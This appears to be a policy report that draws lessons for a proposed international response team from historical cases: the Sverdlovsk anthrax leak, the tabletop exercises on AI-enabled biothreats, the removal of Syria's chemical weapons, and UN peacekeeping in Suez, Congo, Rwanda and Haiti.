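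The investigators were lucky in some ways. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the map of victims still pointed back to the laboratory. With a contagious virus, later infections would soon have blurred the pattern. The autopsy evidence survived only because two doctors took a serious risk.

A quick, honest answer would also have saved lives. Some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them early enough. The authorities handed out antibiotics and vaccine, but they misled local people and doctors about how the disease had spread.

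Even if the Secretary-General's Mechanism had existed in 1979, its mandate would not have covered the accident. The United States could have invoked the Mechanism only by alleging an attack, which would have been false and would have given Moscow another reason to refuse an investigation. Moscow would probably have refused anyway. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit biological sites, but the visits covered only non-military sites and ended a few years later, and the experts never got into the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

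### A joint mechanism and a permanent UN unit

NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for serious outbreaks of unknown origin. It would be based in the UN Secretary-General's office and handle cases that fall between WHO's outbreak response and the existing mechanism for investigating alleged attacks. Health and security experts would study genetic sequences, patient records and other data together, and would visit the site if the host state agreed. If they found signs of an attack, the Secretary-General could open a formal investigation.

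The best feature of NTI's proposal is that it would allow an investigation when an outbreak is dangerous and its cause unclear. At present, a government has to allege an attack before the Secretary-General can send investigators, so they arrive almost as prosecutors. Under NTI's plan, a host state could accept them without admitting anything, and they could start work while samples were still fresh.

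The main weakness is still the need for the host government's consent. China controlled what WHO's experts saw in Wuhan, and it could do the same to a joint mission. In 1979 the Soviet government would have said that the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was already known. Analysts outside the country could still learn something from patients who had travelled or from published genetic sequences, and they could report publicly what the government had withheld. They would have had very little evidence from Sverdlovsk, because the city was closed to foreigners.

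NTI has also called for a permanent facilitator or unit in the Secretary-General's office to coordinate the response to high-consequence biological events, meaning outbreaks that could do exceptional damage. The facilitator or unit would bring doctors, aid agencies and security officials together before an emergency and help settle who does what during one. The joint mechanism would investigate the cause of the outbreak.

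Katz and colleagues found evidence of the problem that the unit is meant to solve. They searched the research literature and official websites for organisations with a role in a deliberate outbreak, then placed each policy that gave an organisation its duties on the timeline of a hypothetical attack. More policies came into play at the first suspicion of an attack than at any other point. Once investigators confirmed the attack, political bodies became more prominent and health bodies less so. Most of the security organisations had no health role, and they had little to do with the health organisations outside such an event.

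So the response would become more complicated, and its leadership less clear, while officials were still arguing about whether there had been an attack. A permanent unit would help. It would also avoid the mistake of UNMEER, the Ebola mission that the UN had to build in the middle of an epidemic. But the study maps only formal duties, which don't always predict how well people cooperate. The Secretary-General also can't give orders to WHO, which answers to its own member states, so the unit would depend on persuasion.

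### The Munich and RAND exercises

No large biological attack has tested these arrangements, so organisations have run exercises based on fictional ones. NTI and the Munich Security Conference held one in February 2025 with 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up, uses AI design tools to modify a common respiratory virus, and releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia.

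The participants discussed the crisis at three points:

| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Thirteen countries have cases, and the virus shows signs of engineering |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators have identified the group and confirmed that it used AI tools |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Vaccination begins, and an international commission examines the origin |

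The final figures come from a mathematical model. At first, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. After 30 days, masks and social distancing cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.44, so the epidemic keeps growing. A 60 per cent cut would have brought the number to 0.96, and the epidemic would have begun to shrink. The model also assumes that one infection in ten causes severe paralysis and that every patient who needs a ventilator but does not get one dies. If every patient who sought a ventilator had received one, the same number of infections would have caused roughly 12 million deaths. The figure of 60 million is therefore the result of one set of assumptions, several of them pessimistic, and not a forecast.

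The participants agreed that the scenario was plausible and that existing institutions, including the BWC and WHO, lacked the technical expertise to deal with it. They most favoured managed access, which means checking who people are and what they are working on before letting them use the most powerful biological design tools. They were much less keen on restricting the data used to train such tools, since so much of it is already public. Some pointed out that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. The participants wanted an international forum on these risks but had little interest in entirely new regimes, which is a problem for NTI's own proposals.

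The choice of participants affects what an exercise finds, and the fourteen people invited to this one were not a representative sample. The group may well have been right to praise the DNA synthesis industry for voluntarily screening its customers, but two of its members worked for Twist Bioscience, a company in that industry.

RAND repeated a single scenario with different groups, which better shows how much the answers depend on the participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten "Viral Uplift" exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Each exercise simulated a meeting of the US National Security Council. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues used the same format for a robot insurgency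 in a companion *Infinite Potential* report.

The participants disagreed about whether AI worsens existing biological threats or changes them completely, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and what should count as grounds for escalation. Their advice depended heavily on these judgements. Better disease surveillance and early warning emerged as the most important capability to build. This is probably the most dependable result, because early warning would help under almost any theory of the threat.

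Exercises like these can show where experienced people disagree and which powers they want but lack, but not how likely an attack is or how a real government would behave with its reputation at stake. In the Munich scenario, investigators enter the extremists' compound and establish what happened within a month of the first reports. Establishing what happened at Sverdlovsk took more than fifteen years, mainly because the government responsible also controlled the site. A harder exercise for a Global Response Team would make Ankovia's own army the source of the leak and have its government insist that contaminated meat was the cause.

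## Removing Syria's chemical weapons

In September 2013 Syria's government, which until recently had denied having chemical weapons, agreed under threat of American bombing to give them all up. Within nine months, foreign ships had carried nearly 1,200 tonnes of chemicals out of a country at war. Nobody had attempted such an operation before, and governments organized it in a few weeks. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons for years.

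### From the attack to Resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN investigators had arrived in Damascus three days earlier. Syria had asked the Secretary-General in March to investigate an earlier attack, which it blamed on rebels, but had then argued for nearly five months about where the team could go.

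The investigators reached the suburbs on 26 August, after Syria agreed to short local ceasefires, and a sniper fired on their convoy. They collected samples, examined survivors and measured rocket debris. Their report of 16 September confirmed the use of chemical weapons "on a relatively large scale". Their mandate did not let them name the culprit, but governments had an independent finding while they were deciding how to respond. They would not have had one if the team had still been negotiating its entry.

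President Obama had prepared air strikes, although Britain's parliament voted against taking part and the US Congress looked reluctant. Syria and Russia, its main ally, acted before they knew whether he would order the strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a framework for eliminating Syria's arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The treaty, which bans possession as well as use, would not bind Syria for another month, but Syria agreed to apply it immediately so that inspectors could start.

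The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council set the timetable on 27 September, and later that day the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made it binding. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reproduces both texts. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else by mid-2014. Inspectors could enter "any and all sites" and question anyone they thought important.

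The resolution also authorised other countries to take, transport and destroy the weapons. They needed this permission because the Convention forbids anyone to transfer chemical weapons, even to a country that plans to destroy them. The same problem had come up when Austria found a few old chemical weapons and had to send them to Germany for destruction (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

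At the meeting, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII and had not approved coercion. The US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said that the Council would use Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed. Both were right, because Syria had a legal duty to comply and the resolution committed the Council to Chapter VII measures if it did not, but imposing them would require another vote, which Russia could veto. The OPCW's decision also stated that it created no precedent, so a future response team could not easily cite it as authority.

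### Moving the chemicals out of a war zone

The first 19 people reached Syria on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. Two weeks later the UN and the OPCW formed a Joint Mission. The OPCW supplied the inspectors, and the UN supplied logistics, security advice and long experience of working in war zones.

The OPCW had started planning for Syria in 2012, but sixteen years of routine inspections had left it poorly suited to an emergency, according to *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review it commissioned. Its contingency plans were untested, and it had never sent staff into a war zone. It asked for volunteers, hired outside specialists, brought back former inspectors and postponed some of its ordinary work. It also had to buy destruction services worth twice its normal annual procurement. Many of the visas Syria issued allowed only one entry, which broke the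 Convention's rules, and Syria did not sign an agreement on the mission's legal status until February 2014.

Syrian workers disabled the production equipment by the 1 November deadline. When fighting kept inspectors from reaching a site, they checked it with sealed video cameras that recorded their own location. Trapp judged this an acceptable substitute for a visit.

The chemicals themselves were harder to deal with. Several countries could have hosted a destruction plant, but all declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*. The United States therefore fitted a cargo vessel, the Cape Ray, with mobile equipment that breaks chemicals down by mixing them with water and other reagents. Denmark and Norway provided two cargo ships to collect the chemicals from the port of Latakia. China, Russia, Britain and several other countries sent naval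 escorts, and Finland sent an emergency response team. Italy provided a port for transferring the most dangerous chemicals to the Cape Ray.

Syria remained responsible for packing the chemicals at 12 storage sites and driving them to Latakia, with equipment from Russia, the United States and China. The first convoy arrived on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing all of the most dangerous chemicals from the country. By late March, only about half of the material due for removal had gone. Fighting halted shipments for a time, but they then sped up, and by late April 92 per cent had left. The rest was at a site that Syria said it could not reach by road. The twentieth and last shipment left on 23 June, and the OPCW-UN Joint Mission announced that all of Syria's declared material had been destroyed or removed from the country.

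The Cape Ray began work in international waters in July. *Statement by the OPCW Director-General on the Destruction of Syrian Chemicals* (Üzümcü, 2014) reported on 19 August that the ship had finished neutralising its 600 tonnes of chemicals. The process left almost ten times that weight in liquid waste, which plants on land then had to treat. The amounts below come from the Arms Control Association, the OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) and *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2015), and Al Arabiya's *All Syria chemical weapons effluent destroyed* (2015).

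| Material | Tonnes | Place of destruction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin | About 130 | Syria | Mostly by April 2014 |
| DF, the main ingredient of sarin | 581 | Cape Ray | August 2014 |
| Mustard agent | About 20 | Cape Ray | August 2014 |
| Other chemicals | Roughly 570 | Britain, Finland and the United States | Around the end of 2015 |
| Liquid waste from the DF | 5,463 | Finland | June 2015 |
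| Liquid waste from the mustard agent | 335.5 | Germany | June 2015 |

Thirty countries and the European Union paid into two trust funds, and the larger had raised just over €50 million by September 2015. That is a small sum for removing an arsenal, but it excludes the ships, escorts and other help that governments provided for free.

### The weapons Syria did not declare

The Joint Mission's figure of 100 per cent covered only what Syria had declared, and Syria kept changing its declaration. It raised its count of munitions in November 2013 and corrected its chemical quantities the following spring. In July 2014 it admitted to having a plant for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Inspectors also found sarin in two objects that Syria had described as abandoned weapons that were not part of its stockpile.

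The OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team in April 2014 to investigate gaps in Syria's declaration by interviewing people from the weapons programme and sampling former sites. In the review, Trapp concedes that this work should ideally have begun at the start. Putting removal first was reasonable, because chemicals taken out of Syria could no longer be used as weapons. But the questions about the declaration became harder to answer once the threat of foreign military action had faded. When President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

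Reports of chlorine attacks began in spring 2014, while convoys were still driving to Latakia. Syria could legally keep chlorine because it has many industrial uses, but using it as a weapon is a violation. Chlorine also disperses quickly. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village four years after an attack, whereas chlorine may leave almost no trace.

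With Syria's consent, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place. Like the declaration team, it had no terms of reference agreed among the member states. Trapp argues in a 2019 paper that this left both teams dependent on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and open to accusations of bias. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, whom Greengarden cites, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent to the government. Most of the attacks they counted came after the disarmament deal.

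In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators found the same chemical markers in this sarin and in samples from the stockpile destroyed aboard the Cape Ray, which suggested that Syria had made it from the same supply of the precursor DF. A response team that destroys a dangerous pathogen would have a similar reason to keep a reference sample under guard, though keeping it would carry risks.

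### Who could name the attacker

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed government forces for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the earlier findings against the government, so the Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures promised in Resolution 2118. That October and November Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate, and its work ended.

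The OPCW then took over the job without the Security Council. Britain campaigned for a new mechanism after a March 2018 attack in Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. In June a special conference of the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. Some members objected that the decision in effect amended the treaty without following the amendment procedure.

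The resulting Investigation and Identification Team reported in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian forces had carried out attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks but more than the Security Council had imposed.

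### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention has a procedure for undeclared weapons. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft treaty for AI, by contrast, a single member of that treaty's council can block an inspection of an undeclared site.

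The host state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has up to 24 hours to propose a different boundary for the site, perhaps a larger one with more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours at the site, the host state's boundary applies. The host state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so it can have about five days' warning in all. It can also cover equipment and remove sensitive papers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

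No member has ever requested such an inspection. Trapp's later paper suggests that governments feared the political risk, and that a failed inspection would damage the procedure. A team that found nothing would have given Syria and Russia a propaganda victory. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must first exhaust other consultations, while others think it can request an inspection immediately. The request must include the information that led to the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source.

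In Syria, OPCW members had an even stronger power to demand inspections and did not use that either. The OPCW's 2013 decision required inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Executive Council could not block the visit. Syria had agreed to both of the procedures that governments did use, fact-finding and the review of its declaration.

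Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. Instead, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah the previous November and seen no violations.

That visit did not prove much. Syria had received ten days' notice of the first inspection there, in January 2017, then postponed it until late February on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have been faster, and little would have been lost by trying one. Inspectors might still have found only chlorine with a plausible civilian use. But a power that nobody dares to use for more than 25 years deters very little. A response team would need to practise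 its inspections in friendly countries so that the first real one was less of a political event.

### After Assad

Syria's new government promised to cooperate, and the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025. Inspectors returned the next month. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the Syrian authorities had found a hidden stock (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). It included raw materials and munitions like those used in wartime attacks. Syria later declared another production facility, a further ingredient for nerve agents and two storage sites.

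The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Syria's UN ambassador accused Israel of endangering search teams with repeated attacks.

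*OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency, says that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the government on 24 November. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that two days later the same news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. The news agency has an obvious interest in good news, but the UN's disarmament chief had already confirmed the earlier progress to the Security Council.

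### Consent under pressure

The threat of bombing got Syria to consent in about three weeks, which was enough to get most of the arsenal out. The threat worked partly because Russia wanted to prevent an American attack and could get Syria to negotiate. But because Russia protected Syria, it faced few consequences for cheating afterwards. A team dealing with the client of a great power may also have to accept weak penalties for cheating in exchange for that power's help in getting consent.

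The mission also depended on Syria every day for guards, drivers and visas. Unlike Iraq in 1991, Syria had not recently lost a war, and it was under no Security Council embargo that inspectors could help to lift. The United States later used force, but this achieved little. After the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and Syrian planes were taking off from the base again within hours.

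Syria's declaration was still useful, because inspectors learned from it where to find 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that they might otherwise have spent years looking for, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a complete list. Omissions could matter more for pathogens or AI models, because one hidden vial or copy of the weights would be enough to start again. Either would also be easier to hide than Syria's bombs and tonnes of chemicals, and inspectors did not find the stock disclosed in 2026 until a government that wanted them there had taken over.

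## United Nations peacekeeping and plans for a standing force

A Global Response Team would need soldiers to hold a laboratory or data centre against its owners' will, and the inspectors in Syria had none. The UN's only soldiers are its peacekeepers, who come from national armies, often arrive late, and normally stay only as long as the host government wants them. In Haiti, peacekeepers also started one of the worst cholera epidemics of recent times.

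### Suez and the three principles

In autumn 1956, Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed the Security Council's attempts to stop the fighting, so the Council referred the crisis to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed a UN force to replace the invading troops. On 4 November the Assembly gave the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, 48 hours to produce a plan. The first UN troops landed in Egypt on 15 November.

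The Assembly could not impose a force on Egypt, so Hammarskjöld had to negotiate with Nasser over which troops would come. Nasser turned away a Canadian infantry regiment, the Queen's Own Rifles, because its name and uniforms were too British. Israel never allowed the force on its side of the border.

Hammarskjöld drew general rules from this experience in a study of October 1958, to which Sheeran and Case (2014), in *The Intervention Brigade*, trace the basic principles of peacekeeping. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* lists them in their present form:

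- **Consent.** The main parties to the conflict accept the mission.
- **Impartiality.** The mission deals even-handedly with all sides. This is different from neutrality, and the UN's guidance compares peacekeepers to a referee, who penalises fouls by either team.
- **Limited force.** Peacekeepers use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. The UN added defence of the mandate in 1973, so that troops could resist armed attempts to stop them from doing their job.

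The need for the host government's consent was the weak point from the beginning. In May 1967 Nasser told the force to leave, and Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, withdrew it. War between Israel and Egypt broke out less than three weeks later. Mali's military government made the same demand in June 2023, and the UN mission left by the end of the year. The United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a training lesson, presents that withdrawal as an example of impartiality, even though someone shot at a UN aircraft as it landed. Even a mission with Chapter VII authority to stay depends on local roads, fuel and airports, so it would not last long against the government's wishes.

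Peacekeeping has a fairly good record where the parties consent. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found in 2008 that peacekeepers cut the risk of a civil war resuming by more than half. That evidence comes from ceasefires that both sides had some reason to keep, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if soldiers entered a laboratory against its owners' wishes.

### Writing a mandate and finding the troops

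One member of the Security Council, known as the penholder, usually drafts the mandate for each mission. France does this for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025) describes the most recent renewal. France circulated a draft on 5 December 2025, held three rounds of negotiations, and then put the text through three "silence procedures", in which a draft stands unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected during this process, and the Council voted on 19 December, a day before the old mandate expired.

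The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2808* (2025) runs to 15 pages. It authorises up to 11,500 soldiers for MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and lets them take "all necessary measures", the usual diplomatic phrase for permission to use force. Protecting civilians comes first among their tasks, which also include army reform, child protection and monitoring an arms embargo. A mandate this long gives a commander broad legal authority but little guidance on what to do first.

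The Secretary-General then has to ask governments for troops, and no government has to provide any. The UN pays contributing governments a little over $1,400 a month for each soldier. Most of the troops come from countries such as Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh, while the United States and China owe the largest shares of the budget. In October 2025, late payments led the UN to plan to withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers. In November 2026, the Council cut the maximum number of soldiers in the Central African Republic by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026).

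Command formally runs from the Secretary-General through the head of UN peacekeeping and the civilian head of mission to the force commander, but contingents often consult their own capitals before doing anything dangerous. Governments also attach "caveats", limits on where their soldiers may go or what they may do. In Resolution 2808, the Security Council asks for as few caveats as possible and complains of "refusal to obey orders" and failure to respond to attacks on civilians.

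In 2000 a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, an Algerian diplomat, said that a traditional mission should be in place within 30 days of Security Council authorisation and a complex one within 90 days. The UN has rarely met these targets. It now keeps a register of units that governments have pledged, including some that should be able to leave within 60 days, but a government can still refuse a request to send its units.

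Governments that pledge standby troops to the UN may still refuse to send them, as they did in Rwanda. On 17 May 1994, almost six weeks into the genocide, the Security Council authorised 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had promised to keep soldiers on standby for the UN, but none agreed to send any. By 25 July the mission had only about 550 troops, and the killing had ended. The Suez force had needed only eleven days because several governments were eager to take part and Hammarskjöld could take its commander and first staff from a UN observer mission already in the region.

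### The Force Intervention Brigade

In November 2012 the M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, captured Goma, a city of about a million people in eastern Congo, while UN peacekeepers stood by. The rebels left after eleven days but remained close to the city. Governments in the region proposed a force to attack them, and on 28 March 2013 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2098. The resolution added an Intervention Brigade to MONUSCO, the UN mission in Congo, with orders to "neutralize" armed groups, alone or alongside the Congolese army.

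The brigade had 3,069 soldiers from Tanzania, South Africa and Malawi. Its commander, a Tanzanian general, reported to MONUSCO's force commander. According to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations, the brigade had three infantry battalions of 850 soldiers each, and the rest served in artillery, special forces and reconnaissance units. The UN requested $90.5 million for the brigade's first year.

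The Council presented this as an exception, "without creating a precedent". The United Nations' *'Intervention Brigade' Authorized as Security Council Grants Mandate Renewal* (2013) shows that several members voted for the brigade with misgivings. Guatemala, which had soldiers in MONUSCO, wanted the brigade to be a separate unit so that the other peacekeepers could still act as an "honest broker". Argentina objected that enforcing peace deserved more than a week of negotiations. Rwanda also voted in favour, although UN investigators had accused it of arming the M23.

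The brigade deployed in July and gave the rebels around Goma 48 hours to disarm. It began offensive operations with attack helicopters and artillery in August, and the M23 gave up in November. The following March, France's ambassador said the idea had worked and could be a model.

The brigade did defeat the M23, but it had help. Western governments had suspended aid to Rwanda and pressed it to stop supporting the rebels, and the Congolese army fought better than it had the year before. The M23 was also an unusually easy target, because it held territory and fought much like a regular army. The Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a group of Ugandan origin that hides in the forest and massacres villagers, was much harder to fight. In December 2017 its fighters overran a base in North Kivu and killed 15 Tanzanian peacekeepers from the brigade.

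### What the brigade did to impartiality

Sheeran and Case conclude that the mandate of the 3,069-soldier brigade made the whole of MONUSCO a party to the war. Peacekeepers normally have the legal protection of civilians, so attacking them is a crime. Once the mission became a party, all its soldiers lost that protection, including those who only guarded camps. Its bases became lawful targets, and harm to civilian staff inside them could be lawful as collateral damage. Some members of the Council were surprised to hear about these risks from the UN's lawyers in April 2013, a month after they had voted.

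When the 2013 resolution passed, the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory argued that it changed less than people supposed, because MONUSCO's Chapter VII mandate already allowed offensive operations. That is a fair reading of the rules, but the resolution also named particular groups to be eliminated and made the government's army a partner. Before then, the mission could claim to use force against anyone who threatened civilians.

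Working with the Congolese army risked associating the UN with its abuses. Resolution 2098 itself condemned the mass rapes that Congolese soldiers had committed around the town of Minova in November 2012. UN policy forbids support for units likely to commit serious abuses, and in early 2015 the mission pulled out of a joint offensive because the government had put two generals with bad human rights records in charge. The decision was right, but it shows that a government can stop a UN force from fighting by appointing commanders the UN cannot support.

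The M23 returned in 2021, this time with much stronger support from Rwanda's army. *Recalibrating MONUSCO*, a brief by Hoinathy, Mooloo and Asanzi for the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, describes how Congolese people turned against a mission that had failed to protect them, and how politicians encouraged the anger before the December 2023 elections. More than 30 people died in anti-UN protests in July 2022. The government then asked the mission to leave, and peacekeepers withdrew from South Kivu in 2024.

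In January 2025 the M23 took Goma again. The Institute for the Study of War's *Africa File Special Edition* reports that UN troops and a separate southern African force at first supported the Congolese army but went on the defensive after heavy losses. The UN's head of peacekeeping confirmed that many Rwandan soldiers were in the city, according to Global Issues' *DR Congo* (2025). Hoinathy and colleagues report that more than 1,000 people died in Goma's capture. Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, fell in February. The southern African force came from the same three countries as the brigade and had a mandate to fight the M23. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The illusion of protection* recounts that its troops ended up confined to barracks and that the region's governments withdrew the force in March.

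A UN brigade helped to defeat a rebel group in 2013 but could not stop one backed by a neighbouring army. Resolution 2808 describes Rwandan forces using surface-to-air missiles and attack drones, and jamming of satellite navigation in areas the M23 holds. A response team that took a laboratory from an armed group would face the same danger if a capable state backed the group.

The M23 still held Goma in June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), although it had withdrawn from some positions farther south. An Ebola case appeared that spring in the city, which the government that had consented to the UN's presence did not control. Congo had asked the UN mission to leave but has paused its departure because it now needs the peacekeepers.

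The brigade is now in its thirteenth year, and the Council still renews it "without creating a precedent". The current mandate expires on 20 December 2026. South Africa is withdrawing its 700 or so soldiers from MONUSCO because, it says, it needs to realign its army's resources. Africanews (2026) reported that the withdrawal would be complete before the end of the year.

Impartiality now matters in practice because the Council has also authorised MONUSCO to help monitor a ceasefire between the government and the M23. China and Russia have delayed this, arguing that the conditions are not yet in place. In November 2026 the mission opened a joint operations centre in Beni with the Congolese and Ugandan armies, according to Radio Okapi's *La MONUSCO, les FARDC et l'UPDF inaugurent un Centre conjoint de coordination* (2026). Coordination may well help against the ADF, which terrorises that area.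 But the M23 has good reason to doubt that MONUSCO will judge ceasefire violations fairly when it has a brigade created to destroy the M23 and shares an operations centre with the government's army.

### Why the UN has no force of its own

The UN's founders expected it to have troops already pledged when a crisis began. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members promised to sign agreements making forces available to the Security Council. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, would direct those forces.

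The committee began work in 1946 and soon deadlocked. The United States wanted a large force to which each of the five permanent members would contribute whatever it did best. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, so that the Americans would not supply most of the ships and aircraft, and wanted the troops to go home soon after each operation. The committee reported in 1948 that it could not agree, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The committee still meets every two weeks but commands no troops. When the Council wants to use military force, as in Kuwait in 1990, it authorises willing governments to do so.

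Later plans aimed at something smaller:

| Plan | Troops | Who could refuse to send them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces (1945) | National units, in numbers to be agreed | Nobody, within the terms of a signed agreement | No agreement signed |
| SHIRBRIG (1996–2009) | 4,000 to 5,000 from national armies | Each government, every time | One deployment as a brigade |
| UN Emergency Peace Service (proposed in 2006) | Roughly 12,000 to 18,000 direct UN employees | Nobody, once the Council gave the order | Never created |

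Denmark and six other countries set up SHIRBRIG, the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade, after the failure in Rwanda. Its soldiers stayed with their own armies but trained to common standards, and a permanent staff near Copenhagen did the planning. The brigade was supposed to be ready to deploy within 30 days and to operate for up to six months.

SHIRBRIG had its one full test in late 2000, when it supplied the headquarters and much of the first force for a UN mission on the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which had agreed to stop fighting. The mission started well because its staff already knew one another. After that, SHIRBRIG mostly lent planners and headquarters staff to missions in Africa. Its members were sending their best troops to Afghanistan and to new European Union battlegroups, and they closed it in June 2009. The permanent staff proved more useful than the promised battalions,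 which is encouraging for a response team that would consist mainly of specialists.

The Emergency Peace Service was a more radical idea, from a group of campaigners and scholars that included the Canadian researcher Peter Langille. The UN would recruit soldiers, police, doctors and other civilians as individuals, train them together at its own bases, and have them ready to leave within 48 hours. They would hand over to ordinary peacekeepers after about six months. Its supporters estimated the service would cost around $2 billion to set up and $1 billion a year to run.

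Advocates wanted direct recruitment mainly because no national parliament could then hold back a contingent at the last minute. They also expected people who had trained together to work better than battalions that first met on deployment. They often cited Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda and who maintained that about 5,000 capable troops could have prevented most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disagreed. He estimated that even a large American intervention, launched once the genocide was clear, would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, a quarter of those who died.

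Governments have refused to create a standing UN force for several reasons. The permanent members do not want the UN to have an army that might act against their interests. President Clinton ruled out American support for one in May 1994, during the Rwandan genocide. Poorer countries suspect that powerful ones would use it to intervene in countries like theirs. Finance ministries dislike paying soldiers to wait for an emergency. A small force could also still be occupied with its first crisis when a second began.

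A more awkward objection is that the Council often does not want to act. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, it voted to cut the UN force there to 270 people. An Emergency Peace Service would have been under the same Council's orders, so it would presumably not have been deployed. A standing force speeds up action once the Council has decided to act, but it does not make the Council decide. Still, Rwanda suffered from both problems, since the Council changed its mind in May and then had nobody to send.

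A few hundred AI engineers and biologists would cost far less than 12,000 soldiers and would frighten governments less, but they would have to borrow troops whenever armed people blocked their way.

### Cholera in Haiti

The UN already had a peacekeeping mission in Haiti when an earthquake killed a vast number of people in January 2010. That October a new contingent arrived from Nepal, where cholera was spreading, and moved into a base beside a stream near Mirebalais. The UN had not tested the soldiers for the disease. Sewage from the base got into the stream, which flows into the Artibonite River, where tens of thousands of Haitians got their water.

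Haiti had recorded no cholera for at least a century, so its people had no immunity and its doctors had never treated it. The first patients lived near the base, and within weeks the disease had spread across the country. By early 2019 the health ministry had counted about 820,000 cases and nearly 9,800 deaths. Surveys suggest that many deaths in the first months went uncounted. Cholera then disappeared for over three years before returning in 2022.

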